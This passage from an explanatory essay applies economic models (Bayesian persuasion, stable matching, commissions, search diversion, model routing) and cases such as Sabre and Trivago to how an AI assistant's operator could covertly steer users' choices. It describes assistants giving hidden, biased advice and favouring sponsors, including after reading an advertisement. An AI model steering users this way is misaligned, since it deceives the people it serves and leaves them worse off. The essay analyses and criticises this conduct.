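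| | Parcels that go to A | Dana's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0% | 0.6 |
| Honest advice | 40% | 1 |
| The operator's best policy if Dana knows it | 80% | 0.6 |
| Always "A", while Dana believes the advice is honest | 100% | 0.4 |

Hidden steering leaves Dana worse off than if she had never asked for advice. Telling her about the steering prevents that harm, but the advice is then worthless to her, so she recovers only 0.2 of the 0.6 that she loses when hidden steering replaces honest advice.

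The harm from hidden steering is greatest when the operator's favourite is rarely the right choice. If A, the operator's favourite, is the better match with probability *p* below one half, Dana gets 1 − *p* under known steering and only *p* under hidden steering. With *p* = 0.1, that is 0.9 against 0.1. If *p* is above one half, she would have picked A anyway, so hidden steering leaves her no worse off than no advice.

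Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has the same structure. A prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty, who are 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get the judge to convict 60% of defendants by choosing which investigations to run and reporting the results truthfully. This works even though the judge knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigations to get convictions.

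Two features of these examples hold much more widely. When the advice leads a user to the operator's least favourite option, she can be certain that the option is right for her, as Dana is when she hears "B". When it leads her to the operator's favourite option, the advice is usually only just good enough for her to follow. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent user does what the operator wants. An operator that couldn't rely on this would recommend A slightly less often, and Dana would end up slightly above 0.6.

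They also prove that no other form of communication would give the operator more than this, as long as the user draws the right conclusions from what she hears. In Dana's case the limit is 80% of parcels. An operator can exceed the limit only if the user has false beliefs about the policy, so the operator has a reason to keep her from learning the truth.

Dana's example also holds prices fixed. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz, 2025) studies a monopolist that recommends a product to customers who can't judge it before they buy. Under some conditions the firm recommends purchases that lower total welfare, and the same can happen when an intermediary makes the recommendations and a separate seller sets the price. Forbidding such recommendations may raise or lower welfare.

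### A second assistant with the opposite interest

Competition between assistants can help Dana more than disclosure can. Suppose she also consults an assistant whose operator earns only when she picks B. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a survey of the field, describes a method for finding what several competing advisers will reveal. Applied to Dana's case, the method implies that the two assistants together tell her the whole truth. If their combined advice left her in any doubt, she would still have to pick one courier, and the operator that earns from the other courier could gain by revealing more.

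This depends on the two operators wanting different things. If both earned more from A, the method would allow the outcome in which A gets 80% of parcels and Dana gains nothing. It also assumes that each operator can reveal whatever it likes, that Dana listens to both, and that she knows both policies. Kamenica warns that the benefits of competition are less certain when advisers can reveal only some kinds of information.

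### Persuading a whole market

Dana's courier accepts every parcel, but when providers also have preferences and limited places, the operator has to persuade both sides at once. *Persuading Stable Matching* (Shaki, Gan and Kraus, 2025) combines Bayesian persuasion with the stable matchings of Gale and Shapley. In its model, the two sides have equal numbers of participants, and everyone must be matched. How much each participant values each partner depends on the state of the world ω. Participants know only the probability μ(ω) of each state, while the operator sees the true one. The operator sends a message *g*, chooses a matching *M*, and earns an amount that depends on who is matched with whom.

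The choice of matching can itself give something away, so participants learn from both *g* and *M*. If σ(*g*, *M* | ω) is the probability that the operator's policy produces this combination in state ω, their new belief in ω is

P(ω | *g*, *M*) = μ(ω) σ(*g*, *M* | ω) / Σ μ(ω′) σ(*g*, *M* | ω′),

where the sum runs over all states ω′. A policy is stable if every matching it chooses has no blocking pair, given the beliefs that participants hold at that point. The operator looks for the stable policy that earns it the most.

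Shaki and colleagues give an example with two participants on each side, retold here with a ride-hailing app. Ines and Jack need rides, and Karim and Lena are drivers. Traffic is equally likely to be heavy or light, and only the app knows which. The app earns 1 if Ines rides with Karim, and nothing from any other pair.

| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, riding with Karim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
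| Ines, riding with Lena | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Jack, riding with Karim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jack, riding with Lena | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Karim, driving Ines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Karim, driving Jack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lena, driving Ines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lena, driving Jack | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

The app operator's favourite matching pairs Ines with Karim and Jack with Lena. If nobody knows the traffic, Ines prefers Lena to Karim (0.5 against 0) and Lena prefers Ines to Jack (0 against −0.5). Ines and Lena then form a blocking pair, so the matching is unstable.

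Suppose instead that the app always announces the traffic. Ines no longer wants Lena when traffic is heavy, and Lena no longer wants Ines when it is light, so the app's favourite matching is stable in both cases and the app earns 1 every time.

The app has steered the market here by giving everyone accurate information. Ines and Lena would each have been better off by 0.5 on average if the app had withheld it and let them ride together. The information hurts them because, whatever the traffic, it gives one of them a reason to refuse the other. This result depends on everyone having to accept a partner. In heavy traffic Lena loses 2 by driving Jack, so a real driver would probably decline the trip.

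### Why naming the match is not enough

In Dana's case the assistant only has to name a courier. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, with a single user, an operator can achieve anything with plain recommendations that it could achieve with elaborate messages.

This fails for the ride-hailing app. If the app sends only the message "Ines with Karim, Jack with Lena" in both kinds of traffic, nobody learns anything about the traffic from it. Ines and Lena therefore keep their original beliefs and block the matching.

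The reason is that the matching is stable in two separate ranges of belief. Let *p* be the probability of heavy traffic. Ines prefers Lena when *p* is below 2/3, and Lena prefers Ines when *p* is above 1/3. They block the matching when *p* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and it is stable outside that range. The messages "heavy" and "light" put *p* at 1 and 0, where the matching is stable, but a single message that covers both cases leaves *p* at 1/2, where Ines and Lena block it.

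An app that could only name matches would sometimes have to use the other matching to make its announcements informative. Its best policy would be to choose its favourite matching two times in three when traffic is heavy and one time in three when traffic is light, for a payoff of 0.5 instead of 1.

Shaki and colleagues prove that the operator never needs to communicate more than who is matched with whom and how each participant would rank the possible partners given what the message reveals. An assistant that adds "with traffic like this, you're better off with Karim" therefore gives the user information about that ranking that a bare assignment can't provide.

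### When an operator can compute its best policy

Whether finding the best policy is fast or NP-hard depends on how varied the participants are, how many states there are, and whether the operator tells everyone the same thing. In the table, "fast" means that computing time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem.

| | One public message | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
| A few types of participant | Fast | Fast |
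| A few states, with no coincidental ties in the values | Fast | NP-hard, even with two states |
| A few states, with ties | NP-hard, even with one state | NP-hard, even with one state |
| Many states and many types | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The case of few types is the most relevant to a large operator, because it could sort its users into segments. When the number of types is fixed, the computing time grows only with the logarithm of the number of participants, so the operator could handle millions of users. The hardness results concern the worst cases, and they do little to protect users from an operator that can settle for a profitable policy instead of the best one.

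Assistants talk to each user separately, so private messages are the natural case for them. In another of Shaki and colleagues' examples, four participants have identical tastes, and the operator can reach its favourite matching only by telling two of them the state of the world and keeping it from the other two. If the first two weren't told, they would want to leave for a provider that would take them. The other two would leave if they learned that the state was bad for them. Users who told each other what they had learned could disrupt this arrangement, a possibility Shaki and colleagues leave to future work.

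### Collecting users' tastes and returning one name

Shaki and colleagues assume that the operator already knows what everyone wants. In practice, the operator has to get users to reveal their preferences. In *Personalized Recommendations on a Matching Platform*, Lee (2019) studies when users will do so, and when they will then follow the operator's recommendations.

In Lee's model, every worker has a speciality and every firm has a taste, each a number between 0 and 1 that nobody else can see. A worker at ω and a firm at θ produce a match worth 1 − (θ − ω)², so a match is worth more when the two numbers are closer. Users send the platform something verifiable, such as a résumé, which can be vague but not false. The platform then recommends one partner to each user. Workers can apply to any firm, and firms can refuse them.

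The platform wants the highest total value, which it gets by pairing people of equal rank, the lowest worker with the lowest firm and so on upwards. This can conflict with what individual users want. Suppose two workers are at 0.1 and 0.5 and two firms are at 0.5 and 0.9. Pairing by rank puts each worker 0.4 from their firm, for a total value of 1.68. The other matching pairs the worker and firm at 0.5 perfectly but leaves the remaining pair 0.8 apart, for a total of 1.36. If everyone could see these numbers, the worker and firm at 0.5 would choose each other, and the platform could not achieve the matching it wants.

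The platform can prevent this by naming each user's recommended partner without saying where that partner is. The middle worker then doesn't know that a perfect match exists, only that people of equal rank tend to be close when tastes are spread similarly on the two sides, so following the recommendation is her best choice. Lee proves that this works in large markets if the two distributions are similar enough that the largest gap between a worker and a firm of the same percentile is smaller than the standard deviation on either side.

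The plan fails when the two sides are too different. If all workers are in the lower half of the scale and all firms in the upper half, a worker near 0.5 can tell that the platform will probably recommend one of the firms farthest from her. She ignores the recommendation and applies elsewhere, and a firm near 0.5 would gladly take her.

Users also tell the platform everything, provided they expect everyone to follow its recommendations. In an example with two workers and two firms, each position is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. A worker above 0.5 would like to seem higher than she is, because that raises her chance of getting the higher firm. The platform therefore assumes the least flattering position consistent with any vague report. If her résumé shows only that she is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, the platform treats her as 0.6, so she can't gain by being vague.

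In the main version of the model, the platform aims for what is best for users as a whole. Lee also considers a platform that maximises profit and can charge each user a different price for each possible partner. It charges each user the full value of her match with the partner of equal rank. For every other partner, it sets a price higher than any match is worth to her. Users still reveal everything and the matching is still the most valuable one, but users keep none of the value. An efficient outcome is therefore not evidence that users benefit from the recommendations.

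### Steering through the order of suggestions

Assistants can also learn what users want by talking to them. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, model a dialogue in which the assistant repeatedly divides the remaining options into groups and asks the user which group she prefers. She starts out knowing nothing about the options. She learns the average value of each group the assistant offers and picks the group with the highest average. The conversation ends when the group she picks has only one option.

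For example, a traveller could stay at one of three hotels.

| | Value to the traveller | What the operator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 5 | $30 |
| Garden | 9 | $10 |
| Station | 0 | $5 |

If the assistant asks "Would you like the Harbour, or something else?", she compares 5 with the average of the other two, which is 4.5. She takes the Harbour and never learns that the Garden is worth 9 to her. If the assistant suggests the Garden first, she compares 9 with an average of 2.5 and takes the Garden. In both cases she makes the best choice given what the assistant has shown her, and the assistant says nothing false.

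Steering can never leave the traveller with an option worth less to her than the average of the whole set. The operator doesn't know her values in advance, so if it always suggested the hotels in the same order, it could do very badly with some travellers. Banchio and colleagues look for the policy with the best guarantee, measured against what the operator would earn if it knew her values. They find that the operator can achieve this guarantee by simply suggesting one option at a time and choosing at random which to suggest first.

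With these three hotels, the best policy is to suggest the Harbour first five times in eight and the Garden first the other three. This guarantees the operator about 69% of what it could earn if it knew the traveller's values. With *n* options, the guarantee is always more than 1/(*n* − 1) of that amount.

The operator can secure a much better guarantee if it can hide options. If the traveller knows nothing about the hidden hotels and has nowhere else to go, its best policy is to show her only the Harbour. If she knows how good the hidden hotels are on average, and leaves whenever that average is better than what she is offered, the operator gains nothing by hiding any. Her knowledge of the hidden options matters more than how the assistant phrases its questions.

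Unlike Dana, this traveller never wonders why the assistant suggested the Harbour first. A more suspicious user would be harder to steer. Banchio and colleagues did much of this work at Google Research and present it as a theoretical exercise. They note that an operator's aims could include safety or fairness as well as profit, and the calculations are the same whatever the aim.

### If the operator cannot commit

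The 80% in Dana's example depends on the operator keeping to its policy. Once she trusts that "A" is right half the time, the operator would earn more by saying "A" every time. If she knows nothing stops it from doing so, she ignores the assistant and picks B. She still gets 0.6, but the operator earns nothing. An operator whose users understand the situation therefore wants to be able to commit to its policy.

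Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where commitment is realistic. American law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials before they enrol patients. Schools and rating agencies publish their grading rules and apply them to many cases. An assistant's operator is most like the rating agency, since it applies one policy to millions of requests. A company may say that payments don't influence its assistant's answers, but this is a commitment only if something would stop the company from breaking its word. How to enforce it is a separate problem.

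Partial credibility can be enough for an adviser to steer its user. Kamenica's survey describes models in which the adviser follows its published policy only some of the time and otherwise says whatever it likes. Suppose Dana knows that the operator keeps to its policy for half of her parcels, but not which half. The operator can publish a policy of recommending A only one time in three when B is better, and always recommend A when it ignores the policy. When B is better, it then recommends A with probability 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2/3. This is the same as before, so A still gets 80% of her parcels.

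The operator can keep doing this until it follows its policy only a third of the time, when the published policy has to be completely honest. Below a third, Dana stops listening and the operator's earnings drop to zero. Kamenica reports that such sudden drops are typical. In this example, partial enforcement of the published policy would not help Dana, because the operator would publish a more honest policy and break it more often.

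Operators may not even need to commit to a policy if users can check what the assistant shows them. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the adviser runs tests in private and then chooses which verifiable results to disclose. The user doesn't know how many tests the adviser could run, so she can't be sure she has seen every result. Under general conditions, the adviser still does as well as if it could commit fully. An assistant that shows genuine reviews or delivery records might therefore gain as much from its advice as it would by committing to a policy, even if the user checks that each fact is true.

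### If users do not know the policy

The assumption that users know the policy is harder to defend, because operators don't publish one in a form that would let Dana calculate that "A" is right half the time. She could still learn this from experience. Suppose she sends many parcels and finds out after each one which courier would have been better. The operator gives honest advice for the first 100 parcels, recommends A for 40 of them, and is right every time. It then recommends A for every parcel.

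Dana keeps a tally and follows "A" as long as it has been right at least half the time. After another 200 parcels, "A" has been right 120 times out of 240, and she is about to stop following it. A has carried 240 of her 300 parcels, or 80%, and she has had the better courier for 180 of them, or 60%. Both percentages are the same as under the operator's best known policy. The operator got more from hidden steering for a while, but only because its earlier honest advice had built up trust.

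Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, prove a general version of this. Their operator can't commit and can change its policy every round, and the user doesn't know the policy but learns from feedback. Whether she is safe depends on how well she learns:

- *No regret* means that, for each piece of advice, she could not have done much better on average by responding to it in the same way every time.
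- *No swap regret* is stricter. It looks separately at each choice she made after each piece of advice, and requires that switching all of those choices to some other option would not have helped much either.

If the user has no swap regret, the operator can't earn more in the long run than under its best known policy, even if it knows exactly how she learns. If she only has no regret, it can sometimes earn significantly more. Lin and Chen construct a case where it does, against a user who favours whatever has done best on average so far. Dana's tally works this way. It limits the operator to 80% with two couriers, but it would not be enough in every market.

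Even the stronger result guarantees only that the operator can't beat its best known policy, under which the advice Dana gets is worth nothing. Learning is also slow. With the standard methods, she needs about four times as many rounds to halve her average shortfall, and they don't help with a choice she makes only once in her life. Lin and Chen also assume that the user has no private information. According to earlier work they cite, an operator can sometimes exploit even a user with no swap regret if she has such information. Most people who ask an assistant for advice know something about their own needs that the assistant doesn't.

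Two recent papers relax the assumption that users know the operator's policy. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the operator commits to a policy, but the user has to estimate it from the messages she has seen. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) is closer to the situation of someone using an assistant, because the user doesn't initially know which of several related policies produced a recommendation, and the policy only partly binds the operator.

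Writing down a policy for an assistant may be difficult. The economist Tadepalli, in the post *Bayesian persuasion*, considers applying the model to persuasive AI and expects that defining the set of possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases. This objection is serious for open-ended conversation but weaker when the choice is between two couriers, because the only states that matter are which courier is better and perhaps by how much.

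The operator can learn about users too. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) covers a user who also hears from another source, such as a friend or a review site, that the operator knows nothing about. The operator tries out policies, works out from the user's choices how informative the other source is, and then chooses a policy that allows for it. Its total loss from having to learn grows at most in proportion to *T*^(3/4), where *T* is the number of rounds, so it may need sixteen times as many rounds to halve its average loss. This is slower than the rate for Dana, but she learns only from her own parcels, while an operator that can pool data from millions of similar users could get through those rounds in a day.

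## How commissions, own services and running costs shape the recommendation

In Dana's example, the operator earned money only when she picked courier A, for no stated reason. How an operator makes money affects which services it wants to recommend, but not every source of income leaves users worse off.

### How operators earn money and what they promise

Advertising has become a regular source of income for companies that run AI assistants. By October 2026, OpenAI was showing ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them. Google announced in May 2025 that it would bring ads to AI Mode.

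Operators can also charge for purchases, as OpenAI briefly did under Instant Checkout. Amazon takes a percentage of outside sellers' sales and also sells products of its own. An operator can save money by answering with a smaller model, which matters most when the user pays a flat monthly price or nothing.

In January 2026, OpenAI promised that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude would carry no ads, that advertisers would not influence its answers, and that the company would explain its reasons if it ever revisited the policy. But a promise about advertisers doesn't cover commissions, the operator's own services or running costs, so an operator could keep it and still favour the hotel that pays the highest booking fee.

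### When commissions tilt advice

Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model an adviser who earns commissions from two competing firms but also loses something when a customer buys the wrong product. The loss could be a fine, future business or a bad conscience. Call it *w*. In the earlier hotel example, let *q* be the probability, in the operator's view, that the Station suits the traveller better than the Harbour. If the hotels pay commissions *f*ₛ and *f*ₕ, the operator recommends the Station whenever

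*q* ≥ 1/2 − (*f*ₛ − *f*ₕ)/(2*w*).

The Station pays a commission of $36 and the Harbour pays $20. If a bad match costs the operator $40, it recommends the Station whenever the Station has more than a 30% chance of being the better choice, so the Harbour can be more than twice as likely to be better and still not be recommended. If a bad match costs the operator $160, the threshold rises to 45%.

Only the difference between the commissions matters. If both hotels paid $36, the threshold would be 50% and the advice would be unbiased. Inderst and Ottaviani show that competition leads to this result when the two firms have equal costs, no matter how little the adviser cares about suitability. But they assume the adviser always prefers a sale to no sale, so an adviser paid equal commissions could still push someone into a trip she doesn't need.

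When costs differ, the firm with lower costs has a larger margin and pays more for recommendations. Favouring that firm somewhat is efficient because it can serve customers more cheaply. Disclosing commissions lowers both firms' payments, but the low-cost firm's payments fall further. This improves efficiency if the adviser cares little about suitability, because the low-cost firm was getting too many customers, but reduces it if the adviser cares a lot. In Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, Ottaviani says that disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation doesn't matter, but that reputation matters in most cases.

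"Efficiency" here means total value. The firms in this model charge customers the full expected value of whatever the adviser recommends, so customers gain nothing when efficiency rises.

They also understand the adviser's incentives. Inderst and Ottaviani's *How (not) to pay for advice* (2011) compares these "wary" customers with "naive" ones, who believe the advice is unbiased. A numerical example shows how much this difference matters. Suppose a customer is equally likely to need a basic or a premium insurance policy. The right policy is worth $100 to her and the wrong one is worth nothing. The basic policy sells at cost. Without advice, she would buy it and get $50 on average.

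The assistant estimates the probability that the premium policy is right, and its estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bad match costs the operator $100. With honest advice, she would pick the right policy 75% of the time.

If she is wary, the seller does best by adding no mark-up to the premium policy, which removes any reason to bias the advice. The operator charges her $25 for honest advice and passes money to the seller. She ends up with $50.

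If she is naive, the advice is free and the premium policy carries a $50 mark-up, all of which goes to the operator as commission. The operator recommends the premium policy whenever it has at least a 25% chance of being right. She expects to get $50 on average but gets $31.25. As in Dana's case, hidden steering leaves her worse off than no advice, and here she also pays a higher price.

This naivety seems common. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey of about six thousand recent buyers of financial products in Europe. More than half thought that advisers, or the staff of a firm selling its own products, gave completely independent advice. Only about 5% of those who had used an adviser or broker reported paying a direct fee.

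Commissions can also improve advice. If a specialised product suits few people, an adviser with no stake in it may not bother to find out who they are. Inderst and Ottaviani show that when customers are wary, a commission can motivate the adviser to investigate, which can make the advice better overall despite the bias. This benefit is probably smaller for an assistant that can read a product's documentation in seconds.

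### When the operator owns one of the services

An operator that owns a provider has a reason to recommend it. In *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, de Cornière and Taylor (2019) study how this incentive changes what providers offer.

Suppose an assistant's operator owns one of two meal-delivery services. Users' tastes are spread evenly between the two, and the worst possible match is worth $30 less to a user than a perfect one. Everyone follows the assistant's advice. If the advice is unbiased, both services charge $30 above cost.

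Now suppose the assistant sends the operator's own service an extra 10% of users, all of whom would have been better off with the rival. Because that service can count on these customers, it raises its mark-up to $32. The rival cuts its mark-up to $28 to win some users back. The assistant is then steering people to the more expensive service, and those it misdirects lose up to $6 each.

The result can reverse when services compete on quality. A free map service funded by ads may earn more per user as it improves, because advertisers pay more to appear beside better content. If the assistant sends it more users, its operator has a stronger reason to invest in it. The favoured service then becomes better than its rival, which gets worse.

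de Cornière and Taylor call the first situation *conflict*, because a service makes more per customer by offering her a worse deal, and the second *congruence*, because it makes more by offering a better one. Bias always harms users as a group under conflict. Under congruence it helps them if improving quality is cheap enough and users don't mind much which service they get. Otherwise the harm from bad matches outweighs the gain in quality.

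Hotels and shops that compete mainly on price are therefore a greater concern than free services that compete on quality. Ownership doesn't always produce bias, either. *Integration and search engine bias* (Cornière and Taylor, 2014), which presents an earlier model, found that a search engine that also publishes content can favour its own content but doesn't necessarily do so.

### When the operator gains from a longer search

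An operator that earns money from attention may want users to look at more options than they need. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models an operator that knows which of two shops each user prefers and chooses how often to send her there first. Users know how often it does this and decide whether to use it.

Suppose a user can visit two shops, and a visit to her favourite is worth $8 to her and a visit to the other is worth $2. Each visit also takes effort, whose dollar value is spread evenly from $0 to $10 across users. The operator earns $1 when a user visits her favourite and $3 when she visits the other.

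If the operator always sends people to their favourite shop first, 80 out of 100 take part. Sixty of them stop there, and the other 20 find visits so easy that they go to both shops whatever the operator does. The operator earns $140. If it sends people to a random shop first, only 60 take part, but half of the 40 among them who would have stopped at their favourite now visit the other shop first, and the operator earns $180.

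More generally, let *r*₁ be the operator's average revenue from a visit to a user's favourite shop and *r*₂ its average revenue from a visit to the other. Let *H* and *L* be what the two visits are worth to her. If *F*(*c*) is the share of users whose effort cost is at most *c*, and *f* is its density, then the operator diverts users when

*r*₁/*r*₂ < [*F*(*H*) − *F*(*L*)] / [(*H* − *L*) *f*(*H*)].

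The right-hand side is 1 when effort costs are evenly spread, as they are here. Diversion is then profitable whenever the less-liked shop brings in more money.

With fixed prices, diversion can only harm users, because some waste effort on an extra visit and others give up altogether. But if the shops set their own prices, diversion can lead them to charge less, because each shop then gets more visitors who prefer its competitor.

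The operator has more reason to be accurate if users can see how accurate it is. Hagiu and Jullien note that if users can't see this, the operator can't sustain accuracy better than a coin toss. Once users have arrived, every detour brings in extra money, and users who understand this will expect detours. This is true even if users' favourite shops pay the operator more.

Gieselmann (2025), in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, finds a similar motive in a two-sided market, where people can also reject each other. In this model, an operator recommends one partner per round and charges for each round. Suppose three ordinary users join a dating app for every sought-after one, and the app can charge at most $50 a round. A match between two sought-after users is worth $400 to each, a mixed match $200, and a match between two ordinary users $100.

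If the app paired equals immediately, everyone would pay $50 and leave. Instead, it can show sought-after users an equal only one time in four and ordinary users an equal one time in two. Sought-after users then search for four rounds on average and pay $200. They are willing to keep searching because a $400 match minus $200 in fees leaves them as much as they would get by settling for an ordinary partner. Ordinary users search for two rounds on average and pay $100, which is all their match is worth.

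With other mixes of users, the app's operator may also want some people to settle for a mismatch. All this requires knowing who will reject whom, so better data about users makes it easier.

The app does this only because it can't charge more. If it could charge each person any price, it would match equals in the first round and take $400 from each sought-after user and $100 from each ordinary one. Gieselmann shows that an operator funded by ads can also have reason to delay matches, because showing someone twice as many ads in one round doesn't bring in twice as much money. In that case the users' time and annoyance are a real loss, not just a transfer of money to the operator.

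An assistant could do the same when a user keeps coming back for another suggestion, for example while looking for a job or a flat. It has less opportunity when she books one hotel and leaves.

### When a cheaper model would do

A subscriber pays the same whether a large or a small model answers her. Suppose an answer costs the operator 3 cents from the large model and half a cent from the small one. For a routine question, a right answer is worth 10 cents to her, and the large model is right 95% of the time and the small one 85%. Using the small model reduces the value she gets by 1 cent on average and saves the operator 2.5 cents. She could easily prefer the small model if the savings lowered her subscription price.

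On a harder question, where a right answer is worth $1 to her, the large model is right 80% of the time and the small model 50%. With the small model, she loses 30 cents on average and the operator saves the same 2.5 cents. But if she can't recognise a wrong answer, she is no more likely to cancel, so the operator still gains by using the small model. Cost-saving therefore harms users most on questions whose answers they can't check.

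When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it introduced a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said it trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and whether answers were correct. It did not name cost as a signal, but cost could still have affected the design. OpenAI did disclose that smaller models would take over once users reached their usage limits.

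Routing doesn't always save the operator money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said shortly after the launch that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Reasoning models generally cost more to run, so the router probably raised OpenAI's costs.

The same incentive affects recommendations. Checking forty hotels costs more than checking four, and the traveller sees one suggestion either way.

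### An operator nobody can bypass

Stability limits an operator's share only if users and providers have an alternative to its assistant. Suppose a user and a provider can together create $10 of value with the assistant's help and nothing without it. Then an outcome in which the operator takes all $10 is stable. The user and provider gain nothing by leaving together, and the operator won't join a new arrangement that gives it less.

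The same is true of a whole market. Suppose the operator takes all of *V*, the value of the best possible matching. No coalition can do better. Without the operator, a coalition can create nothing. With the operator, it can create at most *V*, which the operator already has, so nobody else in it can gain unless the operator loses.

The operator won't necessarily take everything, because with a single match, any other division of the $10 is also stable. But stability doesn't prevent the operator from taking it all.

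Now suppose the user and provider could create $7 by dealing directly. They would leave if they received less than $7 between them, so the operator can take at most $3. In a larger market, the operator can take at most the difference between what everyone can create with it and what they can create without it.

The operator can raise this limit by making the assistant more useful or by making direct dealing less attractive. For example, if its contracts stop hotels from offering lower prices on their own websites, direct dealing might be worth only $5, and the operator could take $5. As with Rosa and her grocer, the limit also depends on what users believe about their alternatives.

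A platform can take surplus from its users and still match them well. *Optimal Platform Design* (Wittbrodt, 2025) studies a monopolist that can't observe its users' types and whose users can't match without it. The monopolist sells them access to different groups of potential partners. The most profitable design pairs every participant with someone of the same type, which is also the most efficient way to match them. The only inefficiency is that the monopolist may exclude some low types to charge the others more.

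Gieselmann's dating app also makes the best matches when it can set its prices freely. An operator that can't be bypassed therefore has less reason to distort its recommendations if it can profit from its prices. Free assistants don't charge users, so they have to earn money from ads, commissions or sales, all of which can depend on what the assistant recommends.

### Competition when users cannot see quality

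Users can also bypass the operator by using a competing assistant. If the $10 match would be worth $9 through a rival, the first operator could take at most $1. But this limit holds only if users know what each assistant's advice is worth.

Inderst and Ottaviani show that competition still helps when they don't. In the insurance example, suppose a rival forces the operator to offer a deal that seems worth $60 to the customer instead of $50.

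| | Fee for advice | Mark-up on premium policy | What she expects | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, wary customer | $25 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| No rival, naive customer | $0 | $50 | $50 | $31.25 |
| Rival, wary customer | $15 | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Rival, naive customer | $0 | $30 | $60 | $53.25 |

The naive customer gains more than the wary one. To make its offer look better, the operator has to accept a lower mark-up on the premium policy. This lowers its commission, so it recommends the policy only when the policy is at least 35% likely to be right for the customer. The gap between what the naive customer expects and what she gets shrinks from $18.75 to $6.75.

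But the gap remains, and the firms have little reason to close it. Inderst and Ottaviani prove that firms earn more from naive customers than from wary ones, even when the firms compete. An operator that explained how commissions work might win some customers from its rivals, but it would lose the extra profit it makes from customers who don't know how they work.

The improvement also depends on a price that customers can see. If two assistants quote the same room rate and differ only in how they choose the hotel, price competition won't make them choose more honestly. A traveller would have to judge the quality of their recommendations herself, which is the task she needed an assistant to do.

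### Airline screens and hotel prices

Airlines faced the same temptation decades before AI assistants. American Airlines and United Airlines supplied travel agents with computer systems, Sabre and Apollo, that listed flights from many airlines. In 1982 American found that agents picked the flight on the first line more than half the time, and one from the first screen 92% of the time. Both airlines gave their own flights better positions. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that this advantage was the reason American had built Sabre.

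In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal regulator, banned airline-owned reservation systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights. The systems had to apply the same criteria to every airline and reveal those criteria on request. But their owners could still choose the criteria. For example, a preference for connections on a single airline helps an airline with a large network without naming it. The rules expired in 2004, after US airlines had largely sold their stakes in the systems.

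Trivago compares hotel prices from different booking sites, which pay it a commission when someone clicks on their offers. Its television advertising presented the site as a way to find a hotel at the best price. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued in 2018, and in January 2020 the Federal Court found that Trivago had misled consumers. Its algorithm gave significant weight to how much the booking sites paid per click. In 66.8% of listings, the most prominent offer was not the cheapest available. In 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million.

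The court could compare offers for the same hotel by price, and it had Trivago's own data and expert evidence about the algorithm. Users themselves could often find a cheaper offer by opening the full list. When an assistant recommends a different hotel because it is "quieter", the user can't check the recommendation simply by comparing prices.

### Whether reputation and subscriptions are enough

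An operator has a good reason not to give bad advice because it wants its users to come back. Inderst and Ottaviani include this in their model by having the adviser lose all future business after a bad match. The value of that business then replaces *w*.

Suppose a traveller pays $20 a month and would otherwise stay for two years, so losing her costs the operator $480. If one bad hotel would make her leave, the Station's extra $16 in commission lowers the operator's threshold for recommending it only from 50% to about 48%, so the commission would have almost no effect on the advice.

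But the traveller leaves over a bad match only if she finds out that it was bad. If one bad match in fifty makes her leave, the operator's expected loss from each is $9.60, so it recommends the Station every time. Inderst and Ottaviani assume that everyone can see how well the product suited the customer. A traveller knows whether her room was noisy, but she usually doesn't know that the Harbour would have been better. The operator's concern for its reputation therefore protects her much more against terrible hotels than against mediocre ones that pay high commissions.

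Subscriptions also help by letting an operator profit from being useful. In *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, Hagiu and Jullien (2013) find that platforms that charge users for access have weaker incentives to divert those users' searches. Their earlier paper shows that access fees usually don't remove the incentive completely. An operator can charge a subscription and still collect commissions on the subscriber's bookings.

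A subscription can also create problems, because it gives the operator a reason to save on running costs. If subscribers leave once they have found what they want, the operator also has a reason to delay helping them find it. A dating app, for example, loses two subscribers when it makes a good match. A travel assistant has less reason to delay, because a traveller who gets a good hotel this year is more likely to use the assistant again next year.

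Honest advice may be hard to sell. In the insurance example, the operator would have to charge $25 for it, while a competitor offers biased advice for free. A customer who believes both are unbiased has no reason to pay.

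## Experiments and audits on steering by AI assistants

The naive customer in the insurance example mistakes biased advice for honest advice. Researchers have begun to test whether people make the same mistake with AI assistants, and how readily the models behind those assistants give biased advice. A model may favour a sponsor because its operator told it to, or without any instruction, for example after reading an advertisement. A product built on that model may not favour sponsors in either way, since the operator decides what instructions the model gets and what it reads. Most experiments so far have used models that researchers told to promote something, so they are evidence that operators could steer users this way, but not that operators are doing so.

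### Shoppers and a chatbot told to sell

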